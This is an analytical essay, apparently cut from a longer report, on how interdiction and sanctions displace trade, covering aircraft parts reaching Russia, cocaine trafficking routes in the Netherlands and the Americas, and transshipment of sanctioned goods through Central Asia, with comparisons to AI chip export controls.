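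Investigators have used customs records to estimate the value of aircraft parts that still reached Russia. Reuters counted at least $1.2 billion worth between May 2022 and June 2023 (*How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air*, republished by The Business Standard). IStories' *Why Russian Airplanes Keep Flying despite the Imposed Sanctions* (2023) found 18 billion roubles' worth (about $189 million) in the year to March 2023, but counted only original spares for Boeing and Airbus aircraft. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found about €1 billion worth, in some 4,000 shipments, between February 2022 and September 2024 (reported by Air Data News in *Russia reportedly received €1 billion in spare parts for Boeing and Airbus*).

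These totals are too far apart to give a reliable monthly figure, and none of them measures how much Russia would have bought without the ban. They do show that a large trade continued despite it. Once a manufacturer has sold a part, the part can pass through many dealers, repair shops and leasing companies around the world. The ban closed the direct route from the factories, but these businesses still had the parts they already held and could buy more.

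The intermediaries were mostly in countries that had not imposed sanctions. The United Arab Emirates supplied half the value of the parts that IStories counted, followed by China and Turkey. UNITED24 Media's *India tied to supply chains sending sanctioned aircraft parts to Russia* reports that China exported at least $961 million of aircraft parts to Russia between March 2022 and February 2026, about four times as much as in the previous four years. The increase is consistent with displacement, although the total may include parts that the sanctions don't cover.

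India's role shows how quickly a new route can develop. *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions* (Matthews, Joyner and colleagues, 2025) traced more than 700 cargoes worth over $50 million from Western companies through India to Russia between January 2023 and September 2024. One intermediary, Allestro, started as a clothing retailer and moved into aircraft parts in 2023. Its revenue rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about €2.8 million.

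The United States responded by sanctioning some of these dealers. In October 2024 it listed 3 of the 12 Indian suppliers that Matthews and colleagues had identified, and it also arrested the owner of another Indian dealer in Miami. But in December 2025 an Indian company called Shreegee sent an engine to the Russian airline S7, according to JBizNews' *Russia's Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*. Washington had sanctioned a related company in 2024, and the two reportedly shared addresses and directors. (Other goods under sanctions have reached Russia in much the same way.)

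Dealers charge for the detour, but by how much varies:

- In a case that US prosecutors brought, three middlemen expected $60,000 in commission on a $500,000 cockpit display, or 12%.
- An Indian trading firm bought two engines for about $17 million and sold them to Rossiya Airlines for about $24 million, a markup of 41%, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in iDNES.cz's *Bezzubé sankce. Rusům se stále daří držet boeingy i airbusy ve vzduchu*.
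- The engine that went to S7 sold for about $3.6 million in Florida and $5.75 million two weeks later, a markup of 60%.
- Russian customers of one large importer paid two to five times the world price, according to BlackSeaNews' *ФСБ контролює підпільні постачання для Boeing і Airbus до РФ*, a third-hand account of a Russian investigation.

With the demand elasticity of −0.5 used earlier, a 41% price increase would cut purchases by about 16%, and a fivefold increase would cut them by 55%. Nobody seems to have measured the actual elasticity, and an airline with a grounded aircraft may pay almost anything for the part it needs. Higher prices also make customs values overstate the quantity of parts. If prices have doubled, $1 billion buys only as many parts as $500 million did before.

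For several years, the ban had little effect on how much Russian airlines flew. On April 30, 2026, they operated 838 aircraft, more than half of them made by Airbus or Boeing, and these numbers had been fairly stable since 2023, according to iDNES.cz. Strong domestic demand also helped the airlines carry almost as many passengers as in 2021.

More recent evidence suggests that the damage is building up. About a fifth of the aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were out of service in the summer of 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). Excluding the state-controlled Aeroflot Group, the share was nearly 30%, and at S7 it was about 32%. In October, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) put the overall rate at twice the normal level and reported that Russia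 had asked to rent Vietnamese aircraft with their crews. If a tenth of the fleet would normally be out of service, the airlines now have about 11% fewer aircraft available than they otherwise would.

Large long-haul aircraft have been affected more. Fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 wide-body Airbus and Boeing aircraft were in use in early 2026, according to Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät*. In 2022, Russia's transport ministry had expected the number to take until 2030 to fall to 52.

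The head of Russia's aviation regulator has warned that, at worst, the country could lose 339 airliners, about a third of its fleet, by 2030 because of repair difficulties, as Gazeta.ru reported in *В Россию в обход санкций ввезли двигатели для самолетов* (2026). Ukraine's foreign intelligence service gives figures that add up to the same total, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Where did Russia source critical components for civil aviation in 2025?*, but about 230 of those aircraft are Russian-made and only 109 are foreign. The ban on Western parts may contribute to both losses, since some Russian aircraft also use them, but much of the forecast decline is in Russian-made aircraft rather than Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

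This trade closely resembles the trade in AI chips in two ways. First, expensive parts have serial numbers, as AI chips and servers do. Matthews and colleagues matched these and other identifiers in Indian import and export records to trace hundreds of individual items to Russia, but only after the parts had arrived. The sellers of the two engines that went to Rossiya had banned re-export to Russia in the contracts, and the buyer ignored the ban. Serial numbers can prove diversion, but they prevent it only if someone checks where the item is before the next sale, or punishes the seller severely enough to deter others.

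Aircraft also need servicing long after delivery. Airlines with many newer Western aircraft have had the most trouble getting engines and maintenance, according to The Moscow Times, while Aeroflot has kept most of its fleet flying. A Boeing pilot told The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that Western suppliers stopped updating navigation data about a month after the manufacturers left, and that crews carried a suitcase of paper charts until Russian replacements appeared six months to a year later.

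Smuggled parts can keep an aircraft flying, but they don't replace the manufacturer's repair shops and engineers, so the effect of the ban has grown as engines have come due for major work. AI servers also need repairs and software updates, but they don't need regular overhauls to stay in use. Cutting off support would therefore probably affect chips that had already arrived less than it affects aircraft, and a buyer might replace the chips with a newer generation before they wore out.

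## What happened to cocaine when one corridor was interdicted?

Cocaine needs no spare parts or servicing once it reaches the buyer, so interdiction (stopping or seizing a flow in transit) can reduce supply only by removing cocaine from the market or making it more expensive to deliver. Critics say interdiction mostly moves the trade elsewhere. They call this the "balloon effect", because a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another. Taken literally, the image implies 100% displacement, since the amount of air in the balloon stays the same. Traffickers have moved when governments closed a route, but researchers have found it much harder to establish how much of the cocaine moved with them.

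### Flights from the Caribbean to Schiphol

In 2001, Dutch authorities arrested 1,303 drug couriers at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. Many couriers flew from Suriname or the Dutch islands in the Caribbean, and some had swallowed dozens of latex-wrapped balls of cocaine. *Fighting Drug Trafficking With a Substance–Oriented Approach* (Jensema, 2010) cites estimates of up to 500 couriers a week. At 500 a week, officials would have been catching only about 5% of them. Traffickers put many couriers on the same flight, knowing that a few arrests would keep officers busy while the rest walked through.

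The Dutch government first hired more officers, prosecutors and judges, and built more cells. The Dutch Ministry of Justice (2004) counted about 3,750 arrests from the start of 2002, but acknowledged that the measures had not reduced the number of arriving couriers enough. By December 2003 the justice system could handle at most 200 new couriers a month, so catching more would have achieved little.

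The next policy avoided this limit. From December 11, 2003, officers checked every passenger, crew member, bag and aircraft arriving from Curaçao, and they soon extended this "100% control" to Aruba, Suriname, Venezuela and the other Dutch islands. Dogs sniffed the passengers, and customs officers interviewed them and scanned their luggage. Anyone suspected of swallowing drugs could have a body scan or wait in custody until they had passed three drug-free stools. First offenders with less than 3 kilograms generally lost the drugs and went on an airline blacklist instead of going to prison.

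The aim was to catch enough couriers to make the route unprofitable. If 80% of the cocaine were caught instead of 5%, a trafficker would have to send 5 kilograms for each kilogram delivered, up from about 1.05.

Staff also screened passengers before they left Curaçao. In the first five days of the new policy, officials arrested 120 couriers, airlines turned away 104 passengers, and another 375 did not show up for their flights, according to a leaked cable from the US Embassy in The Hague (2003).

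The table below combines figures from Jensema and the ministry with later ones from two DutchNews reports, *Customs cocaine seizures total 9,000 kg* (2007) and *Number of drug smugglers intercepted at Schiphol falls by 20%* (2016). Some rows cover the whole airport and others only the high-risk flights.

| Period | Couriers found at Schiphol | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,303 | 1,303 |
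| 2002–2003 | about 3,750 | about 1,900 |
| January 2004–March 2006 | 6,147 | about 2,700 |
| 2006 | 1,410 | 1,410 |
| 2012 | 880 | 880 |
| 2015 | 645 | 645 |

Officials found similar numbers of couriers in 2001 and 2006, but they were probably missing most of them in 2001 and catching most by 2006. If 500 couriers a week arrived in 2001, and officers caught 80% of them in 2006, the number attempting the trip fell by about 93%. Even if only half as many came in 2001 and officers caught 50% in 2006, the fall was 78%. So the controls very likely stopped most couriers from using this route, although a confidential study that Jensema describes attributed most of the effect to the checks on Curaçao.

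Some of the traffic moved to other routes. The US Embassy in The Hague (2004) reported that by February 2004 the justice ministry suspected traffickers were switching from the Dutch islands to Suriname, and French officials worried that couriers would start using their airports. Jensema describes later shifts to other Caribbean islands, other European airports and West Africa. In 2005, more of the cocaine seized at London's Heathrow came on flights from Accra, Ghana, than on flights from any other city. Couriers also returned to Schiphol from places that the full controls didn't cover, including 32 on a single flight from Casablanca in December 2006. Couriers who stayed on the old routes changed how they carried the drugs. The share of detected couriers with drugs inside their bodies rose from 39% in 2002 to 71% in the first years of the full controls.

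There is less evidence of a move to sea cargo. In 2006, Dutch customs seized 4,500 kilograms of cocaine in ships' cargo, about half of the national total. Whether this was an increase depends on which earlier figure is used. In a January 2002 presentation, Dutch investigators attributed 55% of seizures to ships and seaports, but another source put Schiphol's share in 2000 at almost 70%, which would leave at most about 30% for ships and seaports.

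Jensema concludes that the controls had no significant effect on the availability, purity or price of cocaine in the Netherlands or in Europe, but her own figures are less clear. Between 2003 and 2006, the highest street price stayed at €50 a gram, but the lowest rose from €25 to €45, and the share of samples diluted with phenacetin, a former painkiller, rose from 16% to 45%. Both changes are consistent with a shortage, though they may have had other causes. Any shortage was probably small, because couriers carried only part of the supply. The full controls intercepted about 7.5 tonnes from passengers in 27 months, and a single cargo ship can carry several tonnes.

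### The air bridge from Peru to Colombia

As recently as 1995, Peru and Bolivia together produced about two-thirds of the world's cocaine base, a half-processed form of the drug, according to a US government *Drug Intelligence Brief*. Small aircraft carried much of Peru's output to laboratories in Colombia on a route officials called the air bridge. *Squeezing the Balloon* (Friesendorf, 2005) describes how the United States supported efforts to close the route from the late 1980s until 2001. The decisive change came in 1995, when President Alberto Fujimori ordered Peru's armed forces to shoot down suspected trafficking planes.

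The effect in Peru was quick and large. Between April and August 1995 the price of coca leaf fell by more than 60%, and farmers began to abandon the crop, according to the New York Times' *Peru's Drug Successes Erode As Traffickers Adapt* (1999). *The Militarization of the Drug War in Latin America* reports that flights temporarily fell by more than half and that shipping costs rose fivefold, because pilots wanted much more money to risk being shot down. Unsold cocaine base piled up. In November 1996 the Los Angeles Times put the price of coca leaf at $16.90 for 27 pounds, only 37% below the January 1995 price of $26.80, so the price may have partly recovered.

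Coca became much cheaper in Peru, but US officials acknowledged that interdiction had no effect on the price or availability of cocaine in the United States, as *The Militarization of the Drug War in Latin America* also reports.

Increased planting in Colombia explains much of the difference. US satellite estimates show Peru's coca fields shrinking from about 116,000 hectares in 1995 to 51,000 in 1998, a loss of about 65,000. Colombia's more than doubled between 1995 and 1999, to 122,500 hectares, a gain of at least 61,000. The two countries' combined area changed little, although the dates don't match exactly and area is only a rough guide to cocaine yield. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) cites evidence that cultivation moved back towards Peru and Bolivia when Colombia destroyed coca crops in the 2000s, again without changing the total.

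The shootdowns were only one cause of the shift to Colombia. Peru was also pulling up coca plants, and the Colombian drug industry was reorganising in ways that reduced its dependence on Peruvian supplies. Friesendorf concludes that air interdiction contributed to the shift, but he warns against oversimplified accounts of how such side effects arise.

Traffickers who stayed in Peru found other ways to move cocaine out. The Minnesota Daily's *South American antidrug efforts are failing* describes local people carrying raw cocaine by land and river to jungle airstrips, where pilots loaded it within minutes and made short flights just above the treetops to avoid radar. Peru's coca cultivation still fell for years, and the *Drug Intelligence Brief* dates the first increase since 1995 to 2001. Closing the air bridge may have helped shrink the Peruvian industry for several years without making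 cocaine scarcer for American buyers, because Colombian farmers soon planted enough coca to make up for Peru's losses.

### Diverted traffic in Mexico

Before-and-after comparisons like these can mislead because governments often choose when and where to crack down in response to changes in trafficking or violence that are already under way. Dell avoids this problem by using Mexican elections that were close enough for chance to decide the winner.

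President Felipe Calderón and his National Action Party (PAN) led a national campaign against drug trafficking from December 2006, and PAN mayors tended to support it. Dell used a regression discontinuity, comparing municipalities where a PAN candidate for mayor narrowly won with those where one narrowly lost. These places were similar before the vote, so later differences probably came from the result.

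Municipalities that narrowly elected a PAN mayor then had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people. More than 85% of the drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other. Dell attributes the increase to rivals trying to take over after crackdowns weakened the gangs in control.

To find out where the drugs went, Dell built a model of Mexico's road network. In the model, each place that produces drugs sends one unit to the United States by the shortest route to a border crossing or major port. When a PAN mayor takes office after a close election, the model treats that municipality as impassable. Suppose the shortest road from a poppy-growing town to the border is 600 kilometres and passes through town A, and the next shortest is 650 kilometres and passes through town B. If the PAN narrowly wins in A, the model reroutes the drugs through B.

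A second version adds a cost for congestion, because too many shipments at one crossing may attract attention or lead to conflict:

Cost of using a crossing = φ × (drug traffic ÷ number of commercial lanes)<sup>δ</sup>

Here φ sets the size of the cost and δ determines how fast it grows. Dell chose the values that best matched drug seizures before the mayors took office. She found that δ was above 1, which means each extra shipment adds more to the cost than the one before. An alternative route therefore becomes less attractive as displaced traffic moves onto it.

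The model's predictions matched changes in drug seizures. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance that authorities would seize drugs there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7%, and the value of the seized drugs rose by about 18%. The results were similar when Dell left out municipalities next to a narrow PAN win, where soldiers from the crackdown might have made the extra seizures. She also assigned PAN victories at random 1,000 times, and the real estimate was far above almost all the simulated ones. The effect on the value of seizures was less certain when she included elections up to 2010.

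These results concern marijuana, heroin and methamphetamine, which traffickers produce in Mexico. Dell left cocaine out of the route model because it arrives from South America at changing points along the Pacific coast. Cocaine seizures did not rise when a municipality gained a predicted route for the other drugs. Dell takes this as evidence that the police weren't simply searching harder there.

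The 18% figure is the increase in seizures on the new routes, not the share of diverted drugs that reappeared there. Nobody knows how much traffic each route carried before or what share of it the police caught, so the same increase could occur whether half the diverted drugs reappeared or all of them did. Dell says that estimating how much reappeared would require assumptions she could not defend, though she thinks it unlikely that the crackdown greatly reduced drug supply for long.

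Violence moved with the drugs. In a municipality with a new predicted route, the monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Dell roughly estimates that the direct effects of crackdowns on violence were about 30 times larger than these spillover effects.

### Central America as a moving target

*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) presents NarcoLogic, a simulation of cocaine movement through Central America between 2001 and 2014 in which both traffickers and the authorities learn from experience.

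Two large trafficking organisations decide which places to use, and a local group in each place decides where to send its cocaine next. A kilogram costs $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 in value for each kilometre it moves north. Long trips with few stops leave more profit for each group but carry a higher risk of seizure. Every month the authorities patrol the links where they expect the most success. If cocaine moves along one of those links, they seize all of it, and the groups at both ends raise their estimate of the danger. In the basic version of the model, that estimate is:

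Perceived risk = (months with a seizure + 2) ÷ (months observed + 2.5)

After ten months without a seizure, a group puts the risk of a seizure at 16%. After ten months with three seizures, it puts the risk at 40%, adds a larger risk premium to its costs and becomes more likely to send the cocaine by another route. The large organisations open new locations or concentrate on fewer, depending on how much they have lost.

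Magliocca and colleagues compared their simulation's results with US government estimates of cocaine flows in eight parts of Central America. In seven, the simulated amounts broadly followed the estimates and often peaked at about the same time. The model failed to match the estimates in the Petén, a large forested region of northern Guatemala. It did reproduce a southward shift in trafficking. Simulated traffickers started with long, profitable trips to the northern countries, then switched to shorter trips with more stops as they lost shipments, so more cocaine passed through Panama.

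A version of the model without the two large organisations did much worse, which suggests that someone was coordinating routes across the region. But the test was only partly independent, because the researchers had used some of the same estimates to set up the model. Those estimates are also incomplete, since they come from the agencies that are trying to find the cocaine.

When Magliocca and colleagues gave the authorities more patrols, the weight of cocaine seized rose. But beyond the normal level of patrols, the total value of the seized cocaine did not rise significantly, and traffickers did not use fewer places. The researchers conclude that interdiction made trafficking as widespread as it is.

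The model supports that claim about where cocaine travels, but it can't show whether interdiction reduces the total. The amount entering Central America is an input taken from the US estimates, and it rises over the period whatever the simulated authorities do. Real traffickers might respond to heavy losses by sending less cocaine or by sending it through the Caribbean instead, but the model allows for neither.

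Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking boats it suspects of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The number of boats destroyed doesn't show whether the attacks have reduced the total flow of cocaine or moved it to other routes, and neither does the amount of cocaine seized. The research on Mexico and Central America doesn't show this either, because it uses data from 2014 or earlier.

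### When seizures made cocaine scarcer

The best evidence that interdiction can reduce supply comes from Colombia. In 2006 its government began to shift its emphasis from destroying coca plants to seizing cocaine and finding the laboratories that make it. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, 2019) reports that annual seizures rose from 127 tonnes in 2006 to 203 tonnes in 2009, while Colombia's supply net of seizures fell from 522 to 200 tonnes.

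Cocaine prices in the United States rose, as they would in a real shortage. The price of a pure gram rose from about $135 to $185 for purchases of two grams or less, and from $40 to $68 for purchases of 10 to 50 grams.

Seizures can't directly account for most of the fall in supply. They rose by 76 tonnes, but net supply fell by 322, so the other 246 tonnes reflect lower estimates of how much cocaine Colombia could produce. American consumption probably fell much less than supply. With the demand elasticity of about −0.5 that Dell gives for cocaine, a 37% increase in the retail price would reduce consumption by about 15%. For consumption to fall by 62%, as Colombia's net supply did, the elasticity would have to be about −3. Stocks and cocaine from Peru and Bolivia may have filled part of the gap, other countries may have received less, or the supply estimates may be wrong.

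Castillo and colleagues make a more careful case, using monthly data from December 2006 to December 2010 to check whether killings in Mexico rose in months when Colombia seized more cocaine. They reason that when buyers respond little to price, a shortage increases total revenue, which gives gangs more to fight over. In the example above, a 37% higher price and 15% lower sales would raise revenue by about 17%.

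A 1% increase in Colombian seizures did raise Mexico's homicide rate, by about 0.06% to 0.09% overall and by 0.12% to 0.16% in the fifth of municipalities nearest the US border. The increase occurred where at least two cartels were present, as the explanation predicts. This pattern should not have appeared if traffickers could have replaced the lost cocaine at once. The evidence is indirect, though, and it depends on the assumption that seizures in Colombia affect violence in Mexico only by making cocaine scarcer.

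Colombia was Mexico's main cocaine supplier, and its authorities were seizing the drug before it split among the sea and land routes north. Traffickers couldn't make up for those losses by taking a different road through Mexico. The Dutch controls, by contrast, covered only one way into Europe, so traffickers could still use another airport or a ship.

The shortage did not last. More cocaine entered the United States in 2015 than in any other year, according to Magliocca and colleagues.

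## Did restricting transit cut the sanctioned goods reaching Russia?

Lawful trade is easier to track than cocaine smuggling because customs officers usually record goods both when they leave one country and when they enter another. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, economists used these records to study how much of the trade that Western governments had banned still reached Russia by other routes.

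Within weeks of the invasion, the European Union, the United States, Britain and several other governments had banned sales to Russia of many luxury, industrial and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). China, Turkey and most of Russia's neighbours in Central Asia and the Caucasus had not. These bans were upstream controls, and restrictions on transit came later. In February 2023 the EU banned companies from sending dual-use goods through Russia to other countries, and in December 2023 the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. A fall in the goods reaching Russia could therefore be due mostly to the original bans.

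### Routes through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, the Eurasian Economic Union, so goods can move from them into Russia with few checks. Kazakhstan has repeatedly said it opposes sanctions evasion on its territory, but without customs controls on the Russian border it can't properly monitor the trade, according to Ridl, a site that analyses Russian politics.

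In March to December of 2022 and 2023, exports from the EU and Britain to Russia fell to 38% of their 2017–21 average, after adjusting for inflation. Exports to Kyrgyzstan rose to nearly six times their earlier average, those to Armenia more than doubled, and those to Kazakhstan rose by about half. These figures come from *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024). Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argues that the export boom was too large to serve local buyers, although it calls the evidence circumstantial.

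A boom could have other causes, such as new investment in Kazakhstan or higher world prices for machinery. To allow for these, Chupilkin and colleagues used a triple-difference design, which compares sanctioned goods with other goods, the three countries with the rest of the world, and the period after the sanctions with the period before:

Extra rise = (change in sanctioned goods − change in other goods, to the three countries) − (change in sanctioned goods − change in other goods, to the rest of the world)

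Suppose exports to the three countries rise by 80% for sanctioned goods and 50% for other goods, while exports to the rest of the world rise by 10% and 5%. The gap between sanctioned and other goods is 30 percentage points for the three countries and 5 for the rest of the world, so the extra rise is 25 points. This subtraction removes the effect of a boom in Kazakhstan that raises demand for all goods equally, or of a worldwide surge in demand for a particular machine. The study made the same comparison in logarithms, using monthly records for more than 5,000 product groups.

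After the sanctions began, EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by roughly 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. This gap did not exist before the war. It appeared in April 2022 and widened until the end of the summer. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that traders needed about two to four months to set up the new routes. When the economists used a method that gives more weight to large flows, the extra rise was clear for industrial and luxury goods but too small to distinguish from zero for dual-use goods.

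The triple-difference design probably understates how much trade moved to these routes. Many Western companies voluntarily stopped selling to Russia, so some goods that no government had banned also had to take these routes, and the design subtracts that trade along with local demand.

### Goods that never arrived

A lorry travelling from Germany to Kyrgyzstan would often cross Russia. If the driver unloads it near Moscow, German customs records an export to Kyrgyzstan, but Kyrgyz customs never records an import. The German seller may not know that the goods stayed in Russia.

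Chupilkin and colleagues looked for this by dividing each country's recorded imports from Europe by the exports that European countries reported sending there. The ratio is normally close to 1, though small gaps are common because goods take time to travel and import values include freight and insurance. For the three countries, the ratio was stable from 2017 to 2021 but dropped sharply in 2022. More than $2 billion of goods went missing that year, and again in 2023.

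In 2022, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan did not record receiving most of what Europe reported sending them in some product groups. For one group of vehicle parts, they recorded 30% of the reported exports, down from between 89% and 110% before the war. For some engine parts, the share fell from 95% to 17%.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Poor record-keeping in Central Asia wouldn't explain why the gap opened in the year of the sanctions or why it was larger for sanctioned goods. The gap was about ten times smaller for neighbouring countries outside the customs union, where a border officer would normally record the goods leaving Russia. The same test showed no significant increase in missing goods for India, which trades heavily with both Europe and Russia but has no land border with the customs union.

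The researchers also checked whether traders disguised sanctioned goods as similar lawful ones. For example, traders could legally export dental X-ray machines but not X-ray machines for non-medical uses. The researchers found some signs of false labelling but no evidence that it mattered much overall, apparently because naming a false destination was easier.

*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025), a later version of the study, estimates that the missing goods made up around half of all the additional exports from the EU and Britain to the three countries. (The *European Economic Review* published the research in 2026.) Much of the trade recorded as exports to Central Asia therefore never arrived there, so Kazakh or Kyrgyz customs checks could not have stopped it.

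### How much of the lost trade came back?

Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the routes through the three countries, including goods lost on the way, offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact. The offset varied widely between products. In the 2024 version, in over 450 product groups, extra exports to the three countries replaced more than half of the lost direct trade. For laptops the extra exports exceeded the loss, and for printers and porcelain tableware they replaced about 60% of it. Cars with large engines were among the largest groups by value, with $274 million of extra exports against a direct loss of $606 million.

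China and Turkey mattered more in total. The table shows how exports changed between the 2017–21 average and 2022–23, counting only March to December of each year. The first four rows come from Chupilkin and colleagues, and the last divides the gains in rows two to four by the loss in row one.

| Change in exports ($bn) | Dual-use goods | Industrial goods | Luxury goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Britain to Russia | −28.3 | −11.7 | −13.3 |
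| EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| China to Russia | +4.3 | +4.8 | +6.2 |
| Turkey to Russia | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Share of the loss replaced | 25% | 56% | 62% |

Across all three types, these flows replaced about 41% of the loss. This is only a rough measure of displacement. China's total exports were also growing, so some of the increase might have happened without sanctions. On the other hand, the table leaves out the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Hong Kong and many other suppliers. It also counts whole product groups as sanctioned even where the EU banned only some of the items, such as champagne but not prosecco.

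*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) measures the total that reached Russia, using Russian customs data up to December 2023 and the sanctions lists of 35 countries. It treats each combination of a country and a product, such as German pumps, as a separate variety. The banned varieties made up 36% of the value of Russia's imports before the war.

Russia's imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had sanctioned them fell by 62% relative to imports that no country had banned. Imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by almost 150%. Total imports of sanctioned products from all sources fell by 27% relative to other products. Other routes and suppliers had replaced about half of the lost imports.

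Goods could still have entered Russia without appearing in its customs data. If many had, Russian companies that depended on them should have operated much as before. But companies that had imported the sanctioned varieties before the war lost about 14% of their revenue compared with similar companies that hadn't, and the loss was about as large in 2023 as in 2022. Egorov and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the shortage was real.

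The two studies differ on where the replacements came from. Chupilkin and colleagues say that China and Turkey mainly filled the gap by exporting more of their own goods, and Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, similarly found only limited evidence that those countries were forwarding goods from the EU. But Egorov and colleagues had data on each shipment's country of origin, and found that almost all of the increase in imports from friendly countries consisted of goods made elsewhere, particularly in the countries that had imposed sanctions.

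These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a Chinese export record shows that a chip left China but not necessarily who made it or where. The chip could be American and have reached China without passing through the EU. The origin data are therefore better evidence on this question, although traders can lie about origin too. If Egorov and colleagues are right, Western manufacturers still had some influence over much of what reached Russia, because they or their distributors had first sold it to someone.

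Russia also paid higher prices. Chupilkin and colleagues calculated unit values, which are the value of a shipment divided by its quantity. Relative to earlier trends, unit values rose by about 11% for EU exports to Russia, 3% for EU exports to the three neighbouring countries, and around 70% for goods going from those countries to Russia. Some of this increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive models, but intermediaries were probably also charging for their services.

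### The EU's ban on transit through Russia

Until February 2023, a European company could lawfully send dual-use goods across Russia to a buyer in Kazakhstan. The EU then banned this transit, and in June 2023 it extended the ban to industrial goods. Neither ban affected the customs union's internal borders, so goods that actually reached Kazakhstan could still be sent back to Russia.

The transit ban comes closest to directly testing the effect of closing one route, because it initially covered only some of the goods using that route. If the ban worked, missing trade in dual-use goods should have fallen relative to that in other goods. Chupilkin and colleagues found that it did, but they describe the decline as only "somewhat" greater than for other goods and say the ban did not eliminate the practice. Industrial and luxury goods showed no similar improvement in 2023, even though the ban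 covered industrial goods for the second half of the year.

Around the same time, Western governments had begun threatening sanctions against intermediaries, and the ban itself showed traders that officials had noticed the missing goods. From March 2023, the extra exports of every type of sanctioned good to the three countries began to shrink, including goods that could still cross Russia legally, though the decline was somewhat larger for dual-use goods. The ban probably contributed, but a general fear of punishment could explain much of the decline.

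The data on missing goods are also annual, so they can't show whether missing trade in dual-use goods fell just after the ban or at some other point in 2023. Enforcement may have varied within the EU because each member state carries out the sanctions itself. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024) criticised this weakness.

A fall in missing trade doesn't necessarily mean that less reached Russia. A trader who could no longer send a sensor across Russia could send it through Turkey or the UAE, or buy a similar one in China. Chinese and Turkish exports of dual-use goods to Russia rose significantly more than their exports of other goods, but the increase began around the middle of 2022, months before the transit ban. The published estimates combine 2022 and 2023, so they can't show whether the ban caused a further increase.

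Ito compared yearly changes in exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. In 2022, EU exports fell by about $20 billion, and increases from China, India, Turkey and the Caspian countries (Azerbaijan, Iran and Kazakhstan) offset about half of that. In 2023, increases from these countries offset almost all of the EU's further decline. This is consistent with other suppliers replacing EU exports, but because these are yearly changes, the half of the 2022 decline that wasn't offset that year could still have been missing in 2023.

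The route was too small for its closure to matter much. The EU and Britain sent the three countries about $1.6 billion of extra dual-use goods in the ten months covered each year. If half of these goods went missing, which was the average for all goods, the ban could have stopped at most about $0.8 billion, equal to 3% of the direct trade in dual-use goods that Russia had lost. China's direct exports of dual-use goods had grown by more than five times as much.

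The ban also made importing harder for lawful buyers in Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which are landlocked, because few land routes between Europe and Central Asia avoid both Russia and Iran. In 2022 the extra trade with the EU and other advanced economies was equivalent to 8–11% of GDP in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, according to Chupilkin and colleagues, so both governments had a strong reason not to scrutinize it.

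### The threat to banks

On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. A sanctioned bank could lose its accounts at US banks, which it needs to make payments in dollars. For most banks in Istanbul or Dubai, that would be a much greater loss than giving up some Russian customers.

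Blocking payments can disrupt many routes at once. A trader who can't use one border crossing can use another, but still has to pay the supplier. If most large banks refuse the payment, every route that depends on them becomes more expensive. The trader might then have to use cash, barter or a small bank with no US business, all of which are slower and riskier.

There was already some evidence that bank checks could discourage evasion. Chupilkin and colleagues compared goods that traders often buy with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller, with goods that rarely involve one. Banks have to check the customers on both sides before they issue or confirm the letter. The extra rise in sanctioned exports to the three neighbouring countries was less than half as large for goods that often use letters of credit. Bank checks may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of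 goods may differ in other ways.

*The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the period after the order. It found that in 2022 and 2023 the EU's bans raised the cost of trade by only 19%, far less than a fully enforced ban would. With the demand elasticity of −0.5 used earlier, that increase would cut purchases by only about 8%. But in early 2024, stronger enforcement and political pressure on intermediary countries reduced exports to 8% of their pre-war level.

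This very large fall suggests that pressure on several intermediaries at once can reduce trade far more than closing a single route. But it doesn't show how much the threat to banks contributed, because Western officials were also asking governments to stop re-exports and adding trading companies to sanctions lists. The finding also covers only exports from the EU, and Russia could still buy from manufacturers in China.

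Evidence from individual countries is mixed, and much of it can't separate the period before the order from the period after it:

- **Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan.** Their exports of sanctioned dual-use goods to Russia were unusually high in 2022 and 2023, according to Ito, but not clearly so in 2024. This fits a crackdown in early 2024. However, Kazakhstan's total trade with Russia edged up from $28.4 billion in 2023 to $28.7 billion in 2024, according to Ridl, so any effect on sanctioned goods did not show up in trade as a whole.
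- **Turkey.** Its exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose after the invasion, as Ito also found. His data are annual, so they can't show how quickly Turkish banks or traders reacted to the order.
- **The UAE.** It increased its exports of electronic components to Russia more than fifteenfold after the invasion and became the main transshipment hub, according to The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline*. That figure has no separate reading for the months before and after December 2023.
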